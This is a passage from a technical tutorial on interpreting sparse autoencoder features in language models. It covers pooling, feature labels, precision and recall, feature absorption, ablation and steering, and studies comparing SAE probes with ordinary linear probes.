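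A higher threshold helps more if the random activations are mostly weak. If only one in ten of them exceeds the new threshold, the chance that the feature appears falls to 1% in the short emails and 10% in the long ones, and the AUROC of the yes-or-no score falls to 0.54. But the higher threshold may also remove weak activations that do reflect complaints.

The most reliable remedy is to compare texts of similar length. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE features could match two passages from the same document, and every wrong candidate had as many tokens as the right one. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), a study of how to choose training examples, used a fixed length of 256 tokens so that no method could gain by picking longer texts. Cutting every email to 100 tokens could remove the complaint itself, so it is better to pair each complaint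 with an ordinary email of about the same length.

It also helps to report how well token count alone separates the classes. If token count had an AUROC of 0.90 in the invented study, the max-pooled feature's AUROC of 0.91 would be weak evidence that the feature detects complaints.

### What mean-pooled features decode to

Unlike the encoder, the decoder is linear apart from its constant bias, so averaging gives the same result before or after decoding:

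```
mean of x̂_t  =  W_dec (mean of f_t) + b_dec
```

Suppose two features have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the bias is 0, and two tokens have the feature activations (4, 0) and (0, 2). The token reconstructions are also (4, 0) and (0, 2), and their average is (2, 1). Decoding the mean activations gives the same average. Max-pooling the activations instead gives (4, 2), which decodes to a vector that matches neither token's reconstruction nor their average.

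This identity gives mean-pooled features a clear meaning as the parts of an average vector. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, used it to study sentence embeddings, vectors that a model makes by averaging its token vectors. Their dictionaries differ from ordinary SAEs because grammatical labels, such as part of speech, guided the training. They measure how much feature k contributes to the average vector s as:

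```
a_k = (mean activation of k) × (d_k · s)
```

Here d_k is the feature's decoder direction. In the example, s is (2, 1), so the contributions are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1. They add up to 5, the squared length of s, so the first feature accounts for 80% of it.

Tehenan and colleagues assume in this derivation that the SAE reconstructs each token's activation exactly. In practice, an SAE leaves an error on each token, and the average of those errors is missing from the decoded vector. Errors that vary randomly between tokens partly cancel in the average, but an error that recurs on every token remains in full.

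A rare large activation and a constant moderate one can have the same mean. Encoding each token before averaging distinguishes them only when the constant level is below the feature's threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, pre-activations of 0, 0, 4, 0 and of 1, 1, 1, 1 both average to 1, but encoding first gives means of 1 and 0. With 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2, encoding first gives a mean of 2 for both.

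### Binary features

Researchers can also discard a feature's strength and record only whether it was present. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) on three Gemma 2 models, using Google's existing Gemma Scope SAEs. They encoded every token, summed each feature's activations over the text, and recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then trained logistic regression on these binary values for tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

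Storing one email's features as binary values takes 65,536 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, compared with 131 kilobytes at two bytes per feature. Binary values also prevent a few features with huge sums from dominating the classifier, but they make a sum of 1.1 indistinguishable from a sum of 500.

The result also depends on text length. If a feature has an activation of 0.4 on 1% of tokens, its sum is 0.4 in a 100-token text and 4 in a 1,000-token text, so only the longer text gets a 1. Gallifant and colleagues elsewhere describe the result as showing whether a feature's activation was above zero. That description matches the rule for a feature whose JumpReLU threshold is above 1, because a single activation pushes the sum past 1, but it may not match for features with lower thresholds.

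The researchers also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token before summing. Keeping 50 worked better than keeping 20, and this method sometimes did slightly better than binarising all the features. Binarising after this selection could lower the score. They preferred binarising all the features because it did about as well with less computation.

Binary features usually beat both word counts and a linear probe on the model's activations. On toxicity detection in several languages, they reached F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, against 0.80–0.85 for the probe. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

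The comparison by Gallifant and colleagues doesn't show that the SAE caused the improvement, because the probe used only the last token while the SAE features came from every token. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently worse than mean probes even without an SAE, so some or all of the gap could come from pooling. A fairer baseline would pool the raw activations over the same tokens. Gallifant and colleagues also didn't compare the sum with the mean or the maximum, so we can't rank those three from their results.

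### Writing a pooled reconstruction back

Averaging can do much more damage when researchers put the result back into the model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. One of these models, π0.5, processes 50 action tokens at a time to plan the robot's movements.

The researchers trained one kind of SAE on the vectors of single action tokens and another on the average of all 50 vectors. During simulated tasks, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE trained on averages produced only one reconstruction, which they copied to all 50 positions.

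The experiment compared per-token SAEs with averaging SAEs at two layers and two sparsity levels on four sets of tasks, with 30 attempts per combination for each kind of SAE. The robot succeeded in 65.4% of attempts (314 of 480) with the per-token SAEs and in 2.7% (13 of 480) with the averaging SAEs. The per-token SAEs had the higher success rate in all 16 combinations, by at least 26.7 percentage points.

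The reconstruction error did not reveal this failure. In the main experiments, the averaging SAEs had an error of at most 5% of the variance, presumably measured against the averages they were trained to reconstruct. But the 50 tokens carry information about different phases of a movement, such as approaching an object and handling it. Copying one vector to every position erases those differences, even if the SAE reconstructs the average perfectly.

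Another experiment by Grant and colleagues separates the effect of averaging from that of the SAE. They gave a second robot model, X-VLA, meaningless filler text instead of an instruction. They then added the difference that the real instruction would have made to its activations at one early layer:

| What they added | Successful attempts out of 90 |
|---|---|
| A separate difference at each position | 50 |
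| The same, after a per-token SAE | 54 |
| The average difference, without an SAE | 14 |
| The average difference, after an averaging SAE | 2 |
| A random direction of the same size | 3 |

Averaging alone removed most of the effect, and the averaging SAE removed nearly all of what remained.

Keeping the original activations and adding only the SAE's edit worked much better. At one setting for each model, success with the averaging SAE rose from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. There is no such result for π0.5, so we don't know whether its 2.7% would recover too. The improvement also doesn't show that the averaged features contained the missing information, since this method leaves each position's original vector in the stream.

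Grant and colleagues conclude that the right way to pool depends on the model's architecture. They have strong evidence that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT need a separate reconstruction for each token, but weaker evidence that other models don't. In their main comparison, they report that X-VLA had 80.4% success with the averaging SAEs across all layers, and they say that they replaced the activations. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.3% for replacement at the single setting. SmolVLA did equally well with both kinds of SAE, but in that test the researchers changed only the MLP's output and left the rest of the residual stream intact.

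These failures occur when a model has to keep working with the averaged vectors. Classifying a text doesn't require preserving every position. Grant and colleagues themselves pooled features to find ones related to concepts such as "open". They encoded each of the 50 action tokens and took each feature's maximum over them.

### Training the SAE on averages

To get a short list of features for a whole passage, a researcher can train an SAE directly on averaged activation vectors. Wang and colleagues did this with layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a language model with about nine billion weights. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the vectors in each chunk. They trained one SAE, Mean-Chunk, to rebuild that average and another, Cross-Chunk, to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model had processed separately.

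They compared these with two token-level SAEs: an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and one called Temporal, which also learned to give neighbouring tokens similar features. All the SAEs had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per input. For a 128-token chunk, a token-level SAE therefore produces about 16,384 activations and a chunk-level SAE about 128. In most tests, the researchers encoded and then averaged for the token-level SAEs, but averaged and then encoded for the chunk-level ones.

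The chunk-level features were more often about meaning. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a concept that a simple rule, such as a fixed phrase, couldn't explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK.

They also looked for a feature that detects backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" from the test passages, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of them, while the token-level features detected under 5%. But on the original passages, Temporal detected the largest share across the five kinds of reasoning tested. The token-level features seem to have relied on the cue words, which works well when those words are present.

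In the test that matched passages from the same document, the two passages shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the matching passage among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. Cross-Chunk had an advantage in this test because it was trained to predict one passage of a document from another.

These results don't show that averaging first would help with an ordinary SAE, such as those in Gemma Scope 2. The chunk-level SAEs were trained on averages, so the comparison changes both the training and the order of operations. Averaging first also loses a feature's location. A chunk-level SAE can indicate that a 512-token passage contains a complaint, but not which sentence contains it.

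### The last token or the mean

Another option is to read the features at the last token only. Swift and Psounis tested this for choosing 100 examples with which to train a language model to follow instructions. They ran Gemma 3 12B and a 65k-wide Gemma Scope 2 SAE over a large dataset and ranked each feature by:

```
importance = mean activation × decoder length / entropy of its nonzero activations
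```

The entropy is higher when a feature's activations vary more, so the formula favours features that activate consistently and either often or strongly. Because it uses the mean, a weak but common feature can rank as high as a strong but rarer one, which Swift and Psounis intended. They kept the top four features and added a random fifth for variety. They then chose the examples with the highest average activation on these five.

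The paper's main method uses the features at the last token, because only that token's features can depend on the whole text. A separate test on SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, compared this with averaging each feature over all tokens. The score combined a benchmark average with the share of responses that a judge model preferred to a reference response. It was 4.18 with last-token features, 3.68 with averaged features and 2.77 with 100 random examples.

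The gap between the last token and the mean comes almost entirely from the judge's preferences, which were 2.24% and 1.96% respectively. Swift and Psounis used 300 prompts for this evaluation, so the difference is less than one extra win. That is too small a difference to justify choosing one rule over the other, especially with only one model and one dataset.

The top four features are another reason for caution. On Neuronpedia, the description of the first is "possessive 's", and two of the other three concern numbers near quotation marks. Swift and Psounis could find example texts for only one of the four, and those didn't clearly fit its description. If the descriptions are roughly right, the last-token score probably depends a lot on where each text ends. The mean would at least measure how common such punctuation is in the whole text.

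## Checking what a feature responds to and what it does

A feature's description, such as "possessive 's", is a hypothesis, often one that a language model wrote after seeing a few examples. It can be wrong about which texts activate the feature, and even a correct description of those texts may not reveal how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers can check what activates a feature by running the SAE on more text. To find out what the feature does, they have to change its activation and see how the output changes.

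### Reading a feature page

Neuronpedia's page for a feature shows the texts that activated it most strongly, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and its activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active. A histogram shows how common each activation strength is. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the feature activates.

The token lists come from the feature's decoder direction. Its dot product with a token's unembedding column is the feature's direct contribution to that token's logit per unit of activation. Like direct logit attribution, the lists leave out the feature's effects through later blocks, so they are usually more informative for features near the end of the model.

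A feature's label usually describes the input it responds to, so it may not match the tokens the feature promotes in the model's output. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "documentation links and related topics", but the feature promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" and suppresses "official" and "documentation". This would make sense if the feature is active when the text has just mentioned documentation and a heading comes next. A reader can check that guess against the example texts.

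Another Neuronpedia page describes a Gemma 3 27B feature that promotes "plotly", the name of a charting library. The examples come from 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. The feature has a density of 0.008%, so it was active on roughly 9,800 tokens. Twenty top examples would be only 0.2% of those tokens.

A feature's density also depends on the texts used to measure it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a 131k-wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the features never activated. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. A feature that looks dead on a page may still activate on other texts, such as a company's emails.

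### Why top examples mislead

The strongest activations can have a clear theme that the weaker ones lack. Suppose a feature was active on 1,000 tokens, and a researcher checks how many of them are in complaints:

| Activation | Active tokens | In complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 20–40 | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| 0–20 | 900 | 180 | 20% |

The ten top examples all come from complaints, but only 253 of the 1,000 active tokens do, or about 25%. A researcher has to sample from every row to find this. If they took the same number of samples from each row, the average share from complaints would be about 63%, because strong activations would count far too much. They should therefore report each row separately or weight each row by its number of tokens.

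Despite the weak activations, the feature may still detect complaints well with a threshold of 20, but then the claim that it detects complaints should include that threshold.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model writes the label. Labels based only on top examples tended to be concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature. Sampling evenly from ten ranges of activation strength could produce labels too broad to be meaningful. They gave the labelling model 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Labels based on random samples from a broad set covered more of the feature's activity, but sometimes described the top examples less well.

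In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters looked at the 20 examples that activated each feature most strongly, random examples with weaker activations, and the tokens the feature promoted. They counted a feature as interpretable only if the pattern in the top examples was also clear in the weaker ones.

### Precision and recall

A label such as "complaints" makes two claims. One is that an email is a complaint when the feature is active, and the other is that the feature is active when an email is a complaint. Precision measures how often the first claim is true, and recall measures the second. Suppose someone reads 1,000 emails and counts a feature as active if it exceeds a chosen threshold on any token:

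| | Complaint | Other email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Feature inactive | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

```
precision = 60 / 80  = 75%
recall    = 60 / 100 = 60%
```

A researcher who looks only at emails that activate the feature won't find the 40 complaints that didn't activate it. To measure recall, the researcher has to collect complaints without using the feature, for example from customer service records.

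A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on how common complaints are, as the share of correct flags did in the earlier AUROC example. If there were 100 other emails instead of 900, with the same rate of false alarms, precision would be about 96% and recall would still be 60%.

A feature's recall, or sensitivity, is often weaker than its precision. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a way to test recall without a label. A language model writes new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, and the researchers check whether the feature activates on them. Human judges could not distinguish the new texts from the real examples. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to activate on the new texts, and wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

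A feature's precision and recall also vary with the SAE's L0. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that detect a word's first letter, a task where the correct label is never in doubt. Features from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while a high L0 had the opposite effect. No SAE's features matched a linear probe's F1 score.

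### Automatic labelling

People can't practically read examples for 65,536 features, so a language model usually writes the labels. Neuronpedia lists one method that shows the labelling model 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations, along with the ten tokens the feature most promotes. The labels vary in quality. One published label for a Gemma 3 27B feature contains only the labelling model's notes on the examples, which stop before reaching a conclusion.

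A label therefore needs a test of its own. McDougall and colleagues used this procedure for Gemma Scope 2:

1. Collect some texts that activate the feature and some that don't.
2. Show both groups to a language model and ask it to explain what activates the feature.
3. Give the model its explanation and a shuffled list of texts, some of which activate the feature.
4. Ask it to predict which ones do, and compare its answers with the real activations.

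If the model correctly classifies eight of the ten active texts on the list and nine of the ten inactive ones, it scores 17 out of 20, or 85%. Guessing would give about 50%. On SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, features that were active less often scored slightly higher, while width and L0 had little effect.

A poor label can still score highly. If the inactive texts are chosen at random, most will have nothing to do with the feature's topic, so even a vague label will rule them out. "Customer service" might score as well as "complaints about late deliveries". Including inactive texts on a related topic, such as polite questions about deliveries, would make the test harder.

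The balanced list also hides false positives. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and the label leads the model to predict activity on all 100 and on 2% of the others. If the list included ten inactive texts, the model would probably get all ten right. On the full collection, it would wrongly predict activity on about 2,000 texts, so fewer than 5% of its positive predictions would be right.

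In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" but whose label mentions only Socrates. In a random sample of texts, probably none would activate the feature, so the label would appear perfect. McDougall and colleagues avoid this by including active texts. But if nine in ten active texts mention Socrates, the incomplete label would still score about 95% on a list with equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

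Yes-or-no predictions also don't measure how strongly a feature activates. Zhang and Wang instead ask a model to rank three texts with low, medium and high activations, using only the feature's description. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, but for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring.

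The score also depends on whether the test uses whole texts or specific tokens. Paulo and colleagues call tests on whole texts, like the one for Gemma Scope 2, "detection". In their "fuzzing" test, they mark certain tokens and ask whether the feature is active on them. A label that names the right word but leaves out its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it is useful to run both.

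Details like these can affect a label's score more than the feature itself does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variance in label scores, so a score of 85% from one study is hard to compare with 80% from another.

A simple extra check is to write new texts that fit a feature's label and run them through the model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions, and none of the texts activated it. An existing method had labeled another feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, and texts written to fit that label did not activate it either. This second feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the wrong label would have looked reasonable to anyone who read only the top examples.

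### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several narrower features in a larger one. A complaint feature might split into one for late deliveries and one for damaged goods. Each would have low recall for complaints in general, even if the two together caught nearly all complaints.

Chanin and colleagues found two features for words that start with L in a 16k-wide SAE at layer 0. Feature 7112 activates on tokens with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens with an uppercase "L". They point out that such a split can be harmless because both features are easy to identify.

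To detect splits, they train a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature seems to work but doesn't activate on particular words. A narrower feature activates on those words instead, as in the earlier comma example.

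At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same vector identifies its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

Feature 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as high as feature 6510's activations on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of its decoder direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the first-letter information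 that the "short" feature carried.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. So the model may still have information about a complaint when the complaint feature is inactive. A narrower feature for faulty kettles may carry it, the activation may be just below the threshold, or the information may be in the part of the vector that the SAE failed to rebuild. A linear probe on the original vector can help check for this information, because it doesn't depend on how the SAE divided it.

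Zhang and Wang describe a related problem they call feature sharding, in which features with similar decoder directions are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. The features were active on 316 and 57 tokens, but on only 7 of the same tokens. Adding either direction had similar effects on the model's output. A researcher who removed only one feature could underestimate how much the model relies on what the two share.

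### Ablation, steering and patching

The tests so far relate a feature's activations to texts. To test what the feature does, researchers edit the activation vector x while the model runs. Let f be the feature's activation and d its decoder direction. In the example column, x = (4, 5), f = 5 and d = (0.6, 0.8).

| Test | New vector | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − f d | (1, 1) | What changes without the feature? |
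| Steering, α = 5 | x + α d | (7, 9) | What happens if we push the vector along its direction? |
| Feature patching, f′ = 2 | x + (f′ − f) d | (2.2, 2.6) | What if the feature had its value from another text? |
| Full patching | x′ | the other text's vector | Does this position hold information that distinguishes the two texts? |

The first three edits keep the SAE's reconstruction error. After an edit, researchers run the remaining blocks and compare the output with that of an unedited run. They often measure the difference between two logits because it can reveal changes too small to alter the model's answer.

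Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used ablation to study how Pythia 70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". After a phrase like "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb. Removing plural features from the subject noun made it produce singular verbs instead. Other features also responded to plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. Those features would pass a precision and recall test for plural nouns, so the test can't show which features the model uses to choose a verb.

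An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another feature or the reconstruction error may carry the same information.

Patching replaces activations with values from a real run. The TransformerLens tutorial by StefanHex uses a prompt that introduces Alex Hart and ends with "Alex", after which GPT-2 predicts "Hart". A second prompt replaces "Hart" with "Carroll". Copying the residual stream vector at the surname after block 6 from the second run into the first made the model predict "Carroll". Repeating this at every layer and position showed that the surname information moved to the last token mostly around block 10.

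The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Papers use different names depending on the direction of copying. StefanHex calls both directions activation patching, but uses "causal tracing" only for copying activations from the original prompt into the altered one.

StefanHex rarely ablates activations by setting them to zero or to their mean, because this can disrupt the model and give strange results. This is less of a concern for a single SAE feature, since most features are zero on most tokens.

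### Why steering doesn't show normal use

Steering can change a model's behaviour with a direction that the model never uses by itself. Suppose a researcher adds a positive multiple of the unembedding column for "sorry" to the residual stream after the last block. The logit for "sorry" will rise, and if the multiple is large enough, the model will write "sorry" after almost any prompt, even if none of its blocks ever write along that direction.

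The result shows that the rest of the model responds to the direction. To show that the model normally uses a feature, a researcher has to remove it on ordinary texts where it is active at its usual strength and show that the output changes as expected. Replacing the feature's value with its value from another ordinary text is also better evidence than adding an arbitrary amount, because both values occur naturally.

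Steering is still useful for learning what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B feature that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple theme, and a label based on them got a detection score of only 0.6. To score a description of such an effect, they show a language model the steered text and measure how much more likely it finds the description than when it reads ordinary output. They compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how much each one changes the model's output probabilities. Otherwise, a very strong intervention could score well just by making the model repeat one word.

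### Controls for interventions

Removing almost anything from a vector changes the output a little, so the effect of an edit should be compared with a control. The usual control is to make the same edit with random features. These should be active on the test texts, since removing an inactive feature does nothing.

The random features used for comparison should also have a similar activation frequency to the feature being tested and produce an edit of similar size. Ablating a feature moves the vector being edited by the feature's activation, f, multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, d. If a complaint feature has an activation of 30 and a random feature has 3, and both decoder vectors have length 1, removing the complaint feature moves the vector ten times as far. A larger effect might then reflect only the larger edit. Comparing with an SAE whose weights are frozen at random values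 instead tests whether training the SAE helped.

Testing a direction at several strengths helps distinguish a steady effect from an accident. If the direction represents dissatisfaction, adding more of it should usually make the reply more apologetic, at least until the amount added is large enough to disrupt the model. An effect that appears at one strength, disappears at the next and then reverses is weak evidence for the label.

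Researchers also need to test the edit on unrelated text, because removing a complaint feature may make the model worse at everything, not just at answering complaints. In their study of story-like text, Liu and colleagues compared the selected features with ten random sets of the same size. Removing the selected features hurt prediction most on the most story-like texts. It also lowered performance on story completion, without a comparable drop on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation.

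### A worked case: wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) applied most of these tests to features that predict when a model will answer a question incorrectly. They read resid_post in the chat versions of Gemma 3, at layers 17 and 22 of the 1B model and layers 22 and 29 of the 4B model. The features came from Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with widths of 16k and 65k.

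The questions came from eight datasets on topics such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. Each question appeared in three prompt formats, with the answers in several orders. Averaged over the datasets, the 1B model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and the 4B model 58.6%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured the model's preference by the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer's letter minus the highest logit of a wrong letter. A positive margin means that the model ranks the correct answer first.

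**Predicting errors.** They max-pooled each feature over one part of the prompt, then trained logistic regression on up to 1,000 features to separate wrong answers from right ones. On new questions, the average AUROC was 0.715 with features from the final prompt token, 0.662 with those from the answer options and 0.569 with those from the question. With final-token features, AUROC ranged from 0.630 to 0.865 across datasets.

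The features therefore contain some information about errors, but that doesn't make any particular feature an "error feature". The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that selects features associated with false answers. A classifier using the 100 features it selected reached an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers using 100 random active features, so much of the information seems to be spread over many features.

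**Filtering the features.** A feature can predict errors because it responds to something that occurs alongside them, such as a prompt format or a difficult topic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each feature on how much it depended on the correct answer's letter, the prompt format, the order of the answers and the text's topic or length. They excluded features that ranked in the top 20% on any of these scores.

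This filter is relative, so passing it doesn't prove that a feature is free of these influences. Together with other filters, it cut 81,304 candidates to 2,205, and the researchers kept the best 300. They then used direct logit attribution to pick the 55 features whose decoder directions pointed towards the correct or the wrong letter. Of these, 26 still had a warning for a formatting or topic pattern, or for a fairly high score on the four checks.

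**Changing the features.** For each feature, they chose up to ten test prompts on which it was most active and edited every token in the relevant part of the prompt:

```
x_new = x + (τ − f) d
```

For each feature and prompt pair, they set the target activation τ to each of five values: zero, the feature's mean, and f plus one, two and four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits with random active features.

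| Part edited | Features | Interventions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Final token | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Final token | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
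| Final token | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

On the question and options together, the selected features changed the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.014 to 0.067, so the selected features had more influence. But the effect is small, since a change of 0.187 would raise the probability of one of two equally likely answers from 50% to about 55%.

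In these two parts of the prompt, the selected features also spoiled about as many answers as they corrected (36 and 35). They corrected 0.189% of the initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features, but these figures count the same feature and prompt up to five times. When each feature-prompt pair is counted once, the difference is much smaller. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 of 8,256 pairs (0.17%), and the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 of 5,709 (0.14%).

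At the final token, the selected features changed the margin less than random features did. This may be because the filter had removed features tied to answer letters, which may matter most when the model is about to write a letter.

**Strength and stability.** For the question and options, the average margin change grew from 0.164 with an edit of one standard deviation to 0.268 with an edit of four. But it grew steadily in only 51.8% of the feature-prompt pairs, compared with 46.6% for random features. After adjusting for the size of the edit and other differences, the selected features still had a clear advantage over random features for the options, but not for the question. The direction of a feature's effect also didn't reliably stay the same when the prompt format or answer order changed. If a feature represented the cause of an error, its effect should not reverse when option B moves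 to position C.

HalluSAE's features changed the margin far more but didn't correct significantly more errors. About 95% of them failed the filter in every setting where the method had selected them. The median HalluSAE feature was also active on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the selected features at the final token.

That difference makes the margin changes hard to compare, because the steering strength depends on the standard deviation of the feature's activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 when active and 0 otherwise. If it is active on 0.13% of prompts, its standard deviation is 0.36, so the strongest steering adds only 1.4. If it is active on 58%, its standard deviation is 4.9 and the strongest steering adds about 20. HalluSAE's larger effect may therefore come partly from larger edits.

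**Limits.** The random features were not exactly matched to the selected ones in frequency or edit size, although the later adjustment partly corrects for this. The study covers two small models, two layers in each, and questions with a fixed set of answers. It reports no test of the edits on unrelated text. Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, and editing several together might correct errors that editing any single feature cannot.

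## Whether sparse autoencoder features outperform simpler methods

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared their selected features with other SAE features. That can show that some features have more effect than others, but not that anyone needed an SAE in the first place. To find out, researchers have to try a simpler method on the same task, or an SAE that had little chance to learn anything. The right comparison depends on the claim:

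| Claim | Comparison to ask for |
|---|---|
| SAE features detect a concept well | A linear probe with the same labels, tokens and pooling |
| SAE features improve on existing classifiers | The best classifier without them, picked on validation data |
| SAE features still work on new kinds of text | A linear probe tested on the same new texts |
| The SAE has found the model's own features | An SAE trained with some parts frozen at random values |
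| A feature controls what the model writes | A prompt that asks for the concept, and finetuning |

Ordinary probes and prompts have usually beaten SAE features. SAEs with some parts frozen at random values have usually scored lower than fully trained ones, but often by surprisingly little.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used the last token's vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best, and repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

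For the SAE probes, they encoded this vector with a Gemma Scope SAE and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained logistic regression on those features. The alternatives were logistic regression on the original vector and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, one of them may beat an ordinary probe on a test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best validation AUROC for each task and reported its test AUROC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. If the SAE probe is an option, it is chosen for its higher validation score, and the test result drops from 0.90 to 0.88.

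This happened with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help mainly in harder conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to overfit. They tested four:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
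| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with changes such as a new language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

When labels are noisy or inputs are shifted, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so they are unreliable for choosing the best method. In these two settings, the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe chosen in advance.

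In one of the shifted tasks, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature doesn't activate on the French phrase at all. A reader could not have predicted this failure from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

They also asked a language model to rank the eight best features for a task by relevance, so they could drop the irrelevant ones. On two of three shifted tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so reliance on irrelevant features was not the main problem.

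### The multi-token advantage

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all the tokens of a text, and its ordinary probe used the maximum of each raw coordinate. Taking the maximum of raw coordinates makes a weak baseline, as explained above, and Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that it works poorly.

Probes that use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. Max-pooling the SAE features across all tokens raised that share to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers added attention-pooled probes, which can also use every token, to the ordinary methods, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

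Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from pooling. The remainder is hard to interpret because it comes from so few tasks. The researchers say they used 60 tasks, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

The same doubt applies to Gallifant and colleagues' binary SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting features to binary values didn't significantly help.

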